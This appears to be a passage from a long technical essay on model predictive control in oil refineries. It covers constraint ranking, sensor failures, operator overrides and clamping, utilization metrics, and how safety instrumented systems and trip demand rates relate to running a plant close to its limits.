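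Real controllers have many more weights to set, because a single objective may include setpoint errors, the size of valve movements and the distance from economic targets as well as limit violations. Qin and Badgwell report that as controllers grew, engineers found it increasingly hard to express their goals as consistent weights, and this helped motivate the ranked versions of the late 1980s.

Vada and colleagues simulated the top section of the column that separates a cat cracker's products, and gave its limits nine priority levels. They calculated weights that would reproduce this ranking exactly, using penalties on the violations themselves. The weights were 1.0 for the limit ranked first, 113.9 for the second, 62.91 for the third and 1.0 for the last. A weighted objective can therefore sometimes reproduce a ranking, but an engineer who read these weights as an order of importance would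 be badly misled.

The order of the nine levels was mostly commercial. The top four concerned product quality and keeping valuable gasoline out of the cheaper diesel stream, and the fifth put production rate ahead of energy use. Limits that represented physical restrictions were outside the ranking, and the method could not relax them. In the test, a disturbance shifted four temperatures by between 1 and 4 degrees. The controller at first broke the limits ranked second, third and ninth, but was back within all the limits after a minute of simulated time.

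### Solving one rank at a time

DMC-plus, AspenTech's successor to Shell's dynamic matrix control, applies a ranking in its steady-state step by solving a sequence of optimization problems. It starts with the highest-ranked CVs and finds the best result possible within the hard limits on the MVs. It then makes that result a constraint on all later calculations and moves to the next rank. If engineers give several CVs the same rank, the controller spreads the error among them.

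Arnström and Garofalo (2025), in *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control*, write the general method in a compact form. Let g_i(u) ≤ 0 be the limit at rank i, and let ε_i be the amount by which the controller breaks it. At each rank, the controller solves

minimize ε_i², subject to g_i(u) ≤ ε_i and g_j(u) ≤ ε_j* for every higher rank j

where ε_j* is the violation it has already settled on for rank j. In the cooling example, the first calculation finds that the temperature limit can be met, so its violation is 0. The second must keep u at 8 or more, and the smallest pressure violation it can find is 2. If any freedom remained, the controller could use it to make money. Reversing the order gives a flow of 6, so everything depends on who chose the order and why. Arnström and Garofalo treat the division into hard and soft limits as a ranking with only two levels. They tested their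 method on a self-driving car's controller with six.

Some products drop a low-ranked limit instead of minimizing its violation. Elnawawi and colleagues describe industrial controllers that remove the lower-ranked CVs one at a time, solving again after each removal, until a solution exists. This can make the violation larger when going further past the limit is profitable. Suppose extra cooling earns a little money and the valve allows a flow of up to 10. With the pressure limit removed, the optimizer sets the flow to 10, and the pressure ends up 4 units past its limit instead of the 2 it would reach if the violation were minimized. A plant with a sensible ranking could therefore still violate its lower-ranked limits more than necessary.

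Minimizing a violation also doesn't cap its size. If the reactor needs a flow of 12 and the valve can supply it, a controller that follows a strict ranking sets the flow to 12 and breaks the pressure limit by 6. Vada and colleagues illustrate this with two lists of violations in order of rank. Few engineers would want the trade in a real plant, but under a strict ranking (0.10, 0.01, 10,000) is better than (0.10, 0.011, 0), because a reduction of 0.001 at the second rank outweighs any increase at the third.

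One way around this is to give the same variable two limits. Engineers could rank an outer pressure limit, which allows a flow of up to 9, above the temperature limit, and rank the ordinary pressure limit of 6 below it. When the reactor needs 12, the controller stops at 9 and breaks the temperature limit by 3. Vada and colleagues did something similar in their simulation, giving each of the two vapor temperatures an inner range that the controller could relax and an outer range that it could not.

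Ranking the limits in the steady-state step also does not control the path to the targets. Most of the products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed plan that path by minimizing a single weighted sum, so even the top-ranked temperature may exceed its limit for several minutes before settling within it. DMC-plus also switches itself off, with a warning, if it cannot find a way to stop a variable such as a tank level from rising or falling indefinitely, however the other limits are ranked.

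*Augmented Lagrangian methods for convex optimization with priority constraints* (2026) proposes a way to find the smallest violations in order of priority, and reports that the earlier methods it builds on treat all constraints alike.

### When an instrument fails

A failed instrument can also force the controller to give something up. Grosdidier, Froisy and Hammann included such a failure in their 1988 simulation of a cat cracker's regenerator, which used a ranked controller sold by Setpoint. When the oxygen analyzer failed, the controller was left with only the temperatures of the flue gas and the catalyst bed, which respond to feed and air in almost the same way.

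Controlling two such similar variables separately takes very large moves. Suppose a unit of air raises both the bed and flue gas temperatures by 1 degree, while a unit of feed raises the bed temperature by 1 degree and the flue gas temperature by 1.01. To raise the flue gas temperature by 1 degree without changing the bed temperature, the controller would have to add 100 units of feed and remove 100 units of air. In the 1988 simulation, part of the software detected this problem and followed a preset priority, controlling only the flue gas temperature. With that part switched off, the same failure produced erratic and unacceptable moves.

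This was a demonstration of a commercial product on a fault that its developers had chosen, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does. Dropping one temperature was reasonable because the two normally move together. They can diverge in a real regenerator, for instance when carbon monoxide burns above the bed and heats the gas but not the catalyst. Holding one temperature then no longer controls the other.

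The products in Qin and Badgwell's survey handled failed measurements according to how important engineers had said they were. When a noncritical measurement failed, DMC-plus and Honeywell's RMPCT substituted the value their model predicted and kept running, with no way to check that prediction. If the failure lasted too long, RMPCT stopped trying to control the variable. When a critical measurement failed, both products switched off immediately, and operators had to run the unit without them.

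All this depends on the software detecting the sensor failure. Most of the products detected only complete failures, in which the reading goes outside a preset range. They generally did not detect a sensor that was biased or drifting but still gave plausible readings, though newer products may do better.

Ranking a variable higher can make an undetected drift in its sensor more harmful, because the controller will break lower-ranked limits by more to keep that variable within its own. Suppose the reactor in the cooling example actually needs a flow of 5, but its thermometer has drifted upward and the controller calculates that it needs 8. With temperature ranked first, the controller sets the flow to 8 and unnecessarily breaks the pressure limit by 2. With equal weights, it would have set the flow to 7 and broken the pressure limit by 1.

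### What a ranking can protect

Ranking limits is still some of the better evidence that people can manage an optimizer's tendency to operate close to them. Someone has to decide in advance which limit the plant will relax first, and write that decision in a form others can dispute. An operator who has never seen the controller's equations can ask why product quality ranks above compressor load. The same operator could do little to question a weight of 113.9 or the penalties in a reinforcement-learning reward.

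The protection covers only limits that someone has listed, modelled and measured. The controller gives no weight to damage that nobody wrote a constraint for, such as slow corrosion in a pipe. If the model has the wrong sign for the effect of cooling on pressure, the controller may make a violation worse instead of reducing it.

A ranking also does not control how often the plant violates a limit. If the column exceeds its pressure limit every hot afternoon, the plant spends part of each summer inside its protective margin, even though the operator limit on the display has not changed and the controller is following the agreed order. People might well get used to this, which would be a form of margin erosion that does not show up in a list of changes to the limits.

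There seem to be no published figures on how often refineries review their rankings or find them wrong. Elnawawi and colleagues found more than 20,000 articles on MPC, but very few dealt with the day-to-day problems of engineers and operators. The closest thing to the missing data is a chart they developed at Burnaby. It shows the status of each variable over time, with a separate color for limits that the controller "gave up" because it could find no solution. They designed it for troubleshooting, and in one case used it to investigate a drop in the cracker's feed rate in 32 hours of minute-by-minute data. A refinery that kept the same records for several years could measure how often and by how much the controller gave up each limit, and check whether anyone had reconsidered the ranking afterwards.

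## Who sets the limits, and what do operators do when they distrust the controller?

Engineers rank a controller's constraints when they set it up, but people keep changing the limits while it runs. Engineers set the outer limits, which depend on the equipment. Operators enter tighter limits and adjust them during a shift. Planners, who work out what the whole refinery should buy and make, send targets such as a feed rate, which often become limits in the controller too.

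### How a weekly plan becomes a limit

At one cat cracker described in the refining magazine PTQ (2022), the planning team ran a linear program every week and chose between pushing more oil through the unit and converting more of each barrel. It usually chose more oil. The team then gave the control room a target for total feed, and operations staff slowly raised the controller's upper limit on feed until the unit reached the target.

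Suppose the limit is 50,000 barrels a day and the planners want 51,000. An operator raises it by 200. At the next interval the controller's steady-state step finds room for another 200 barrels, and feed rises over the following minutes unless another limit stops it. After a few such steps the regenerator temperature or the compressor may well do so. On the cracker in PTQ's account, the process engineer and the operators then adjusted other limits by hand, including those on the temperature at the top of the riser, the pipe where hot catalyst meets the oil. The unit was fouling unusually fast, so they also had to work around new restrictions. One weekly decision about feed therefore led to a series of other changes. (The article argues that this manual work wastes money, and it promotes a neural-network controller as the remedy.)

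*Crude-unit control system pays off at Louisiana refinery* (Robertson, Meziou and Murphy, 1998) describes a similar arrangement at Marathon Ashland's Garyville refinery. Engineers set up the controller to maximize the flow of crude oil into the unit, and staff entered the planners' target as the upper limit on that flow. Much of the time, the controller was used to keep the flow from falling below the target when something else interfered.

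The Garyville article also contains a rare published example of staff loosening an equipment limit. They tested a higher maximum pressure for the crude column on the controller's offline simulator, watched other limits such as the load on the heaters, and then relaxed the pressure limit. The article does not say how close the new limit was to the column's design pressure or who approved the change. Two of its three authors worked for the controller's vendor, and they present the episode as an extra benefit of the software.

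Elnawawi and colleagues explain that the software records each variable's measured value, target, and upper and lower limits at every interval. The cat cracker at Burnaby has more than 400 of these trends. They show when a limit was changed and by how much, but not who changed it or why.

Routine reviews of these controllers mostly leave out changes to limits. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) lists what each group in a company typically monitors, and changes to limits are not on the list. Operations staff check every day or week whether the controller is on and whether the basic loops work. Engineers review the core technology every month or quarter, and managers look at usage and financial impact two to four times a year. *Using Advance Control to Monitor Plant Performance and Economics* (Trenchard, 2018) adds that these controllers are largely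 under the control engineer's influence and give little feedback to process engineers or operations managers. Trenchard worked for Honeywell, which sells such controllers.

Some companies do more. Dennis Cima of Chevron told McMillan and Weiner (2013), in *The Route to Model Predictive Control Success*, that his company keeps historical records of its MPC performance indicators and checks them for bad data before managers see them. But these indicators mainly measure whether the controller is working and how much it earns. A refinery could have the data to reconstruct years of limit changes without anyone having examined them as a series.

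### The forms of override

Operators can switch the controller off, and Elnawawi and colleagues describe this as part of the design. They say the process industries trust operators with a lot of autonomy, so engineers put MPC above a layer of basic loops that can run without it. If the controller behaves erratically, the operator can take over without having to persuade anyone first.

A less drastic option is to remove one variable and leave the rest running, though the effect depends on the variable. In the earlier two-variable example, the controller maximized 3F + 2T with feed F at most 7, temperature T at most 5 and a compressor that could handle F + T of at most 10. It settled at F = 7 and T = 3. If an operator removes the compressor load because its sensor is misbehaving, the controller raises T to 5 and keeps F at 7, which puts a load of 12 on a compressor that can handle 10. Removing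 a CV also removes its limit from the calculation, which can use up margin unless the operator monitors the variable manually.

Operators can also leave everything switched on and narrow a variable's limits until it can hardly move, which engineers call clamping or pinching. Suppose the operator in the example wants a steady temperature during an upset and sets both temperature limits to 5. The compressor then has room for only 5 units of feed, so the controller cuts feed from 7 to 5 and profit drops from 27 to 25. Someone who comes on shift later and looks only at the feed will see the controller cutting production for no obvious reason.

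Guerlain and colleagues noted in 2002 that people clamp variables because of faulty instruments or local operating conditions, and Elnawawi and colleagues found the problem still common two decades later. Conditions can take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then people may have forgotten the clamp. The controller is left with one fewer variable to adjust and has to reach its targets through unwanted moves.

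Clamping may be a sensible response to a bad controller. *For Robust, Maintainable Advanced Control, Keep It Simple*, a talk to chemical engineers, warns that when operators clamp manipulated variables to prevent poor moves, the cause is usually a faulty or missing part of the model, which retuning will not fix. The talk treats operators as customers, and low usage as a sign that they don't find the controller useful.

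### Switched on but unable to move

The usual measure of a controller's use is its service factor, the share of time it is on. Clamping does not affect this figure, but it lowers utilization, the share in which the controller is free to act. Suppose a controller with ten MVs is on for 95 hours out of 100, and operators have clamped six of the MVs throughout. Its service factor is 95%, but if utilization is the share of MV-hours in which the controller is free to move the MV, its utilization is 38%.

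A Shell survey found an average service factor of 86% for advanced process control (APC), the wider category that includes MPC, and a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon found 77%. *Best practices improve control system performance*, published in Oil & Gas Journal in 2006, reports both figures and adds that it is not uncommon to find controllers disabled, or with limits "pinched in by operators".

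Companies calculate these figures differently. Kozub of Shell reported in *Controller Performance Monitoring and Diagnosis* (2002) that some took a weighted average over the variables, while in extreme cases others counted a controller as in service whenever it was on, however many of its variables were inactive. Patwardhan and McIntyre of the software company Matrikon reported in *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2008) that they quite often found controllers that were in use but had tightened limits on critical MVs. They proposed measuring "effective utilization", based on how many MVs the controller can still move. Matrikon sold controller-monitoring software, so it stood to gain if customers stopped trusting the service factor.

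Utilization is also an imperfect measure, because a variable can be at a limit for good reasons. In the two-variable example, feed is at its maximum because it earns the most money, so only one of the two MVs is free even though nobody has overridden anything. Kozub published data from about two weeks of routine operation of a controller with 18 CVs and 10 MVs. Only four or five MVs were mostly free, and the controller was driving five or six CVs to their limits. The other MVs seemed to be stuck at their own limits, which could have been clamps or ordinary economic limits. To tell the difference, someone has to compare each limit with its normal value, as Vargan and colleagues did for the column at Slovnaft.

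The same caution applies to good results. Robertson and colleagues report that monthly utilization at Garyville never fell below 97.5% in 22 months. They do not define utilization, and the figure may be closer to a service factor.

### Kern's criticism and the argument over simpler controllers

Allan Kern, a control engineer at the refiner Tesoro, was one of the more persistent critics of how the industry measured its successes. In *Online monitoring of multivariable control utilization and benefits* (2005), he wrote that basic questions remained about how effectively plants used MPC and what they gained from it. He called past measures of both inadequate and proposed new indicators.

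Digital Refining's overview of the debate also cites Kern's view that a plant's ordinary control system can do much of what APC does, more easily and more cheaply. In the two-variable example, an engineer could write a rule that runs feed at its maximum and then raises the temperature until the compressor is full, which would earn the same 27 as the optimizer. MPC earns more only when the best combination of limits changes, for instance because prices move or a pump loses capacity. A controller could therefore keep its unit at a limit all day and earn no more than simpler controls would.

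Practitioners also disagreed about how much a controller's model should include. In a series of editorials, Zak Friedman had suggested that engineers prune the matrices of their MPC controllers, the tables of how each MV affects each CV. Pierre Latour, another APC specialist, thought Friedman had gone too far. Kern wrote in *More on APC designs for minimum maintenance*, a column for the magazine Hydrocarbon Processing, that Friedman had perhaps struck the right balance. If operators clamp variables because the controller makes odd moves based on doubtful entries in the table, removing those entries gives them one less reason to clamp.

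Forbes and colleagues give practical arguments for smaller controllers. People can follow them more easily, and can switch one off while the others keep running. When one performs badly, there are fewer models to check. But a smaller controller can't optimize across the whole process. Cima agreed that large controllers are harder to maintain, but said that Chevron combines units in one controller when a bottleneck in one unit limits production in another.

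Garyville is evidence that a large controller can keep working. Its controller had 59 CVs and 29 MVs and was still delivering its original benefits after two and a half years, according to its vendor and owner. The refinery had put a senior operator on the project team and given every console operator six hours of classroom training. An engineer was always available to fix small problems. Robertson and colleagues say that operators came to trust the controller and reported faults promptly, which made it easier to maintain. Cima describes the opposite case, in which the developer moves on, nobody can adapt the controller to changes in the process, and it gets turned off.

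Published figures on how many controllers stay profitable are rough. Hydrocarbon Processing's *APC maintenance scheduling* cites several articles reporting that within 18 to 24 months, more than half of APC installations are gone or give no better performance than the plant had before them. Digital Refining quotes two other practitioners, Jubien and McIlwain, who thought in 2009 that poorly performing applications probably outnumbered good ones. Forbes and colleagues cite a survey in Japan in which 33% of MPC users named dealing with deteriorating performance as a major problem.

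The 2006 Oil & Gas Journal article gives the most specific figures, but no source for them. It reports that 25% of applications fail within months, 40% fail within about three years, 25% keep delivering reduced benefits, and 10% deliver more over time. Al-Hamadah and Patwardhan, in *Advanced Process Controls Across the Hydrocarbon Value Chain*, write that universal standards for measuring the economics of APC are virtually nonexistent, so two companies could report very different success rates for similar controllers.

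Reports of high service factors and low benefits can both be accurate if many controllers are on but clamped. But the same pattern would appear if operators left the controllers alone and the models went out of date. *APC maintenance scheduling* names process changes since engineers built the model as a primary reason for the shortfall. None of these sources separates the benefits lost to override from those lost to ageing models.

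### Why a correct move can look wrong

Operators learn from experience what happens when one variable moves and the others stay fixed, but an optimizer usually moves other variables too. Suppose that in the two-variable example a quality measure rises by 1 for each unit of feed and by 2 for each unit of temperature. On manual control, an extra unit of feed raises quality by 1. With the controller on and the compressor at capacity, an extra unit of feed forces the temperature down by 1, so quality changes by 1 − 2 = −1. The effect of feed on quality has changed sign even though nothing is broken.

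Engineers calculate these altered effects by a procedure called partial pivoting. They divide the MVs into those that are free and those at a limit, and the CVs into those at a limit and those between limits. For the effect of the limited MVs on the CVs between limits, the formula is

K′ = K₂₂ − K₂₁ K₁₁⁻¹ K₁₂

where K₂₂ is their direct effect, K₁₂ is their effect on the CVs at limits, and K₁₁ and K₂₁ are the effects of the free MVs on the CVs at limits and on those between limits. In the example K₂₂ is 1, K₂₁ is 2 and the other two are 1, which gives −1. Elnawawi and colleagues report that engineers often do this sort of analysis in elaborate spreadsheets that belong to their companies. An operator in the middle of a shift sees only the result.

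Forbes and colleagues give an example from a paper machine, where steam in two dryer sections controls the paper's moisture at two points. A disturbance pushes both readings off target. With two separate control loops, one reading returns to its target while the other stays off because its steam supply has reached its maximum. MPC uses the remaining steam capacity to bring the second reading closer to target, which pushes the first below its target. To someone used to separate loops, MPC seems to have overreacted.

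In a higher-stakes case at Burnaby in September 2019, the controller kept lowering the target for the cracker's riser temperature for about 14 hours, though that temperature normally sat at its upper limit. Elnawawi and colleagues traced this to the valve that lets hot catalyst into the riser. Because of an earlier upset, the unit needed a larger pressure drop across this valve. If that pressure drop falls too low, oil vapor can flow backwards into the regenerator and possibly explode. The controller had three manipulated variables that could maintain it: the pressure difference between the reactor and the regenerator, the riser temperature, and the feed rate. The pressure difference had already reached its limit, so the controller lowered the riser temperature. An operator who mistook this for a malfunction and clamped the temperature would have left the controller with only the feed rate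 to maintain the pressure drop.

The researchers found explanations like this by charting each variable's status and discarding the variables whose status had not changed. When they investigated a drop in feed rate, this reduced 108 variables to about 30. They then looked up which of those affected the feed and found that the trouble had started in a column downstream. The controller had been adding steam for hours to keep that column's temperature and ethane content within limits. When the pressure drop across the column surged, the controller reduced feed to the whole unit. The researchers think an engineer can find this answer much faster with their charts than with spreadsheets, but they collected only informal feedback from plant engineers and did not run a formal usability study.

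Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues had identified the display problem long before, in *The MPC elucidator* (2002). They used cognitive task analysis to study what operators have to notice, work out and decide in their job. They found that the usual MPC screens, tables of numbers spread over several pages, did not effectively help operators monitor the controller, diagnose its problems or control it. They designed an alternative display and presented it as a case study, but people in the industry later told Elnawawi and colleagues that companies had not adopted it as widely as expected.

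A testbed from IIT Madras might eventually measure how confident operators are in MPC, which few earlier studies had tried to quantify. *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control and Human Operators* (Ranjan and Kaisare, 2020) describes a simulated plant with two reactors and a separator, in which too much heat turns the desired product into an unwanted one. An MPC controller adjusts the temperatures through basic loops, and the researchers can introduce faults and disturbances. The software logs every keystroke and mouse movement, and the setup can accommodate eye trackers and EEG, which records brain activity. The published summary gives no results, though it mentions observations of several test subjects to come. The testbed shows the controller's actions in a table, the format that Guerlain and colleagues had criticized, so it could provide a baseline for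 testing better displays.

Forbes and colleagues describe two ways operators may respond to a controller they don't understand or trust. Some switch it off whenever they can't explain a move, possibly for the rest of the shift. Others hand it all responsibility and blame it for every problem in the plant. Forbes and colleagues recommend displaying the controller's predictions of where the process is heading, highlighting the limits constraining it, and discussing examples of surprising but correct moves. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013) adds that operators sometimes disable a controller after it has been unfairly blamed for an incident.

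These observations come from experienced practitioners, and nobody seems to have measured how common either response is. The sources also draw on one another. Ranjan and Kaisare take their account of why operators switch MPC off from Forbes and colleagues, who recommend Guerlain and colleagues on human factors.

Handing over responsibility matters for safety because an operator who has stopped keeping track of what the controller is doing is less likely to override it when it is wrong. Operators also quickly lose their feel for how far to move the variables by hand, according to a practitioner quoted in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC*. To address this, Chevron makes proficiency in MPC part of operator certification, according to Cima.

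### Does override protect the margin?

An operator can stop or restrain the optimizer at once, without understanding its calculation or relying on it to comply, and operators evidently do so. How much safety margin this restores depends on how they intervene. In the regenerator example, lowering the temperature limit from 718 °C to 712 °C increases the protective margin from 42 degrees to 48. Clamping an MV adds nothing to that margin and leaves the controller with one fewer way to keep the temperature down. Removing the temperature from the controller leaves only the operator to watch the limit.

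Kern considered frequent manual intervention a problem rather than a safeguard. In *Understanding multi-variable control (and industry’s missing advance process control metric)* (2020), written when he ran his own APC consultancy, he said it leads to more alarms and constraint violations because people act inconsistently and late. This is plausible for ordinary disturbances, which a working controller handles better than a busy person. It is less persuasive when the model is wrong or a sensor has drifted, because the controller will then be consistently wrong.

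Operator overrides limit what decades of MPC in refineries can show about safety. If the averages from Shell and Solomon are typical, controllers were off between 14% and 23% of the time, and for some further share of the time they were on but clamped. Some installations were therefore never a test of whether a plant can run safely for years with an optimizer holding it at its limits. Their safety records partly reflect operators restraining the optimizer. This is decent evidence for keeping an override that people are willing to use, but weak evidence that the optimizer would have been safe without one.

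An operator who can tighten a limit can also loosen it, up to the outer limit the engineers have set. Almost no one has measured how often operators loosen limits. At Slovnaft, operators had tightened three of the seven limits that Vargan and colleagues compared and loosened none, but the comparison covered only one column at one hour. The evidence from Garyville is a single relaxed pressure limit, with no indication of how many others there were.

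The published advice on maintaining MPC mostly encourages people to loosen limits. Patwardhan and McIntyre list "regularly challenging the application limits" among the most valuable things a control engineer can do. Operators at Garyville often checked the shadow prices to see which limits were holding back production. Elnawawi and colleagues describe a patented method for identifying which limits operators should adjust so the controller can reach its proper targets. This is reasonable when the limit is a clamp that somebody forgot to remove. But these methods look for limits that cost money or restrict the controller, so they miss limits that someone has set too loose.

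## What protects the plant when the controller fails or is switched off?

An operator who switches off an MPC controller during an upset takes over the unit wherever the optimizer had put it. Krebsbach and Musliner (2003), in *Plant + Control System + Human*, considered this a serious danger. Until the switch-off, they wrote, advanced control has been pushing the unit into the furthest "corners" of its operating region. If a fault then violates one of the optimizer's assumptions, conditions worsen quickly because the plant is already close to where it can "fall off a cliff". The operator often begins the recovery without knowing how close the plant is to disaster.

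The evidence behind the warning is thin. The two researchers, one of them at Honeywell, had visited more than five refineries and recorded operations during more than a week of formal observation, but they published only a four-page extended abstract and called their evidence anecdotal. The passage about corners describes no particular upset and gives no numbers. It also leads up to a proposal for AEGIS, an automated assistant that they had helped to develop.

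A linear program does put a plant in "corners." Operators can clamp or remove single variables, so Krebsbach and Musliner's claim that advanced control is all-or-nothing is less accurate. They do report, however, that people typically turn the whole controller off in abnormal situations.

### How much time a margin buys

The invented regenerator has an operator limit of 718 °C, an alarm at 730 °C and a trip at 745 °C. If the controller goes off and the temperature starts rising by 0.5 °C a minute, a unit that was 3 °C below the operator limit reaches it in 6 minutes, and one that was 12 °C below reaches it in 24.

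| Starting temperature | Minutes to operator limit | Minutes to alarm | Minutes to trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 715 °C | 6 | 30 | 60 |
| 706 °C | 24 | 48 | 78 |

The optimizer has cut the time available to respond by 18 minutes. This matters most to an operator who is already watching the temperature, because one who reacts only to the alarm has 30 minutes before the trip either way. If the temperature rises by 5 °C a minute instead, the loss is less than 2 minutes, and the alarm comes only 3 minutes before the trip. The operating margin therefore helps most in slow upsets and makes little difference in fast ones.

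Running the plant at a corner also leaves the operator with fewer ways to respond. If the air blower is already at its maximum, for example, the operator cannot correct a problem by adding air.

Switching off MPC leaves the basic loops running, and they can make an upset worse. Krebsbach and Musliner studied a case in which a blower malfunctioned and a cat cracker lost half its combustion air. The temperature in the riser fell. The loop controlling that temperature would normally respond by letting in more hot catalyst, but with so little air, more catalyst would have lowered the temperature further. The plant's official procedure was to enter an abnormally low temperature setpoint to keep the loop from adding catalyst. An operator who had just switched off MPC would have had to know this procedure and use it in time.

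### Alarm floods and lost practice

The operator may have to do all this while hundreds of alarms sound. Digital Refining's *Alarm floods and plant incidents* explains that engineers typically configure alarms for normal operation, so many go off together when the plant changes state and many variables leave their normal ranges. The first alarm or two point to the cause, and most of the rest are redundant.

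EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems, sets a target of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Alarm rates at some plants have been far higher. HPOG reports that operators at the Longford gas plant in Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998, received 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before an explosion, according to the official report quoted in Yokogawa's *Too Much Information*. Divided evenly, that left each operator less than five seconds per alarm.

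These figures come from plants that had disasters, so they don't show how common alarm floods are. They also don't measure how an optimizer affects floods. Running at several limits at once might well make floods worse, because more variables start close to their alarm settings.

As the controller becomes more reliable, operators also get less practice running the unit by hand. Someone who works 1,800 hours a year gets 90 hours of manual operation if the controller is on 95% of the time, but only 18 hours at 99%. A staffing method from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, HSE (2001), rates sites partly on whether all operators regularly practice major-hazard scenarios, on a simulator or at a desk, and whether people who cover for others work a minimum time in the control room each month. These criteria are sensible, but there seem to be no published measurements of how quickly refinery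 operators lose manual skill under MPC, or how much of it simulators restore.

### Protection that works without the controller

If neither the controller nor the operator stops the temperature from rising, the safety instrumented system (SIS) should. Oktem, Seider and colleagues (2013) describe a process variable moving outward from a green belt through yellow and orange to red, setting off alarms as it goes. When it enters the red belt, the safety systems attempt an emergency shutdown, and an accident follows if they fail. Many pressure vessels also have a relief valve, which opens mechanically when the pressure exceeds its setting. The valve needs no computer or electronic sensor, but it cannot stop a vessel from overheating.

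IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the international standard for safety instrumented systems (SIS) in the process industries. The original version, IEC (2003), requires a plant's ordinary control system to be separate from the SIS, and independent enough not to compromise it, unless the company qualifies the control system to the same standard. Without this separation, one fault could both cause an upset and disable the protection against it.

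The standard also limits how much safety a company may attribute to ordinary control. A company may not assume that an unqualified control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If it counts that system as a layer of protection, it must assume that the system reduces risk by a factor of less than 10. A trip counts for a factor of 10 to 100 at the lowest safety integrity level (SIL 1), 100 to 1,000 at SIL 2 and 1,000 to 10,000 at SIL 3. MPC works through the ordinary control system, so a refinery can claim little formal safety credit for it, however well it performs.

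The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) lists further reasons for separation, including cybersecurity and easier validation. It also notes that people change control systems far more often than safety systems. With separate equipment, engineers can update an MPC model or reorder its limits without reopening the trip logic. That logic can stay simple because the trip only has to compare a measured temperature with 745 °C, whatever caused the rise. For SIL 2 trips that run on a general-purpose industrial controller, the 2003 standard requires an assessment showing that the system uses neither artificial intelligence nor dynamic reconfiguration.

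### Spending safety without touching a safety device

Each time the plant reaches the trip point, it places a demand on the SIS. The expected number of times a year that the plant needs the trip and the trip fails is

failures per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

Suppose a trip fails once in 100 demands. With one demand every ten years, it fails once in a thousand years. With one demand a year, it fails once in a hundred years. The plant is then ten times as likely to have an accident that the trip should have prevented, even though the device, its settings and its test records are the same.

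The product overstates the risk when demands are frequent. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, gives a more accurate formula for a simple trip:

H = λ(1 − e^(−DT/2))

Here H is the number of failures a year as defined above, D is the number of demands a year, λ is the number of times a year the trip breaks unnoticed, and T is the time between tests in years. A trip that breaks once in 50 years and is tested every year stays broken for half a year on average before the test reveals it. It is therefore out of action about 1% of the time, which could explain the one-in-100 figure.

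| Demands per year | Simple product | King's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00098 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0079 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.020 |

The trip breaks 0.02 times a year, and the failures cannot outnumber those breakdowns, however often the plant needs the trip. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) likewise found, in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, that the standard failure-on-demand formulas become very conservative as demands grow more frequent. Most trips are not needed that often, though. In figures that King gathered from specialists in oil, gas, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, only 8 of 273 safety functions faced more than one demand a year.

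A refinery could compensate for more demands on a safety trip by testing it more often, up to a point. In *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) calculated how often to test a trip that relieves pressure in a flare drum and is backed up by a mechanical device. By the standard calculation, the trip needed about 4 tests a year to meet the risk target at two demands a year, and 36 at twenty. They consider such frequent testing unrealistic and say it would wear out the equipment. They suggest also counting successful responses to real demands as tests.

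The demand rate in a safety study is often an estimate, and it can be badly wrong. In King's example, also of a flare drum, the project team expected few demands until operations staff estimated about 22 a year. Grone (2019), in *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance*, describes a heater at a small refinery whose designers had assumed one low-fuel-pressure trip every 30 years. After budget cuts, staff serviced the fuel gas filter once a year instead of once a quarter. It clogged, and the heater tripped five times in five years. The safety system hadn't changed, and staff had tested it regularly.

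Grone works for Schneider Electric, which sells safety systems. He calculates that the heater now needed SIL 3 instead of SIL 1 and puts the shortfall at two orders of magnitude, although an increase from one demand in 30 years to one a year is only a factor of 30. Poor maintenance caused the increase, not an optimizer, but the case shows that a change outside the SIS can use up much of the protection the SIS was supposed to provide.

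### Does MPC cause more demands or fewer?

Running closer to a limit activates the trip more often only if upsets that would have stopped short of it now reach it. Chemical Processing's *Safety Instrumented Systems* treats the demand rate, which is how often the trip is needed, as determined by the frequency of failures that could cause a trip. That is right for a failure that keeps raising the temperature until something stops it, because the temperature will reach the 745 °C trip point wherever it started.

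Other upsets end by themselves. If one raises the temperature by 35 degrees and then fades, a regenerator that started at 703 °C peaks at 738 °C and does not trip, while one that started at 712 °C reaches 747 °C and does. Suppose runaway failures happen once in ten years and upsets that add 33 to 42 degrees happen once in five years. Raising the average temperature from 703 to 712 °C then increases demands on the trip from 0.1 to 0.3 a year. If the trip fails on one demand in 100, its expected failures rise from 0.001 to 0.003 a year.

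Defenders of MPC reply that it steadies the plant and so prevents upsets. In this example, it would have to prevent two-thirds of both kinds to bring demands back to 0.1 a year. That may be achievable where upsets come from changes the controller handles well, such as a switch of crude oil, but MPC can do much less about a blower that breaks down. Oil & Gas Journal's *Japan refiner implements crude unit multivariable controller* describes a unit that switched crude oils every two to five days. Without advanced control, the unit took a long time to settle after the most severe switches, which occasionally led to incidents.

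Most of the published figures concern ordinary variation. PTQ's *Q4 2024 Issue* (2024) reports that advanced control at the Deer Park refinery cut the standard deviation of the regenerator bed temperature from 4.7 to 1.7. Taking these figures as degrees Celsius, suppose the invented regenerator had the same reduction and its average stayed three standard deviations below the 718 °C limit. The average would rise from about 704 to 713 °C, and the distance to the trip would shrink from 41 to 32 degrees but grow from about 9 to 19 standard deviations. Ordinary variation would practically never reach the trip in either case, so the reduction is of little use for judging the risk from rare upsets that could reach it.

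Vendors and practitioners also claim safety benefits directly. *General Objectives and Benefits of an Advanced Process Control System* lists greater plant safety as an aim of advanced process control, but it describes a design for a refinery that had not yet been built.

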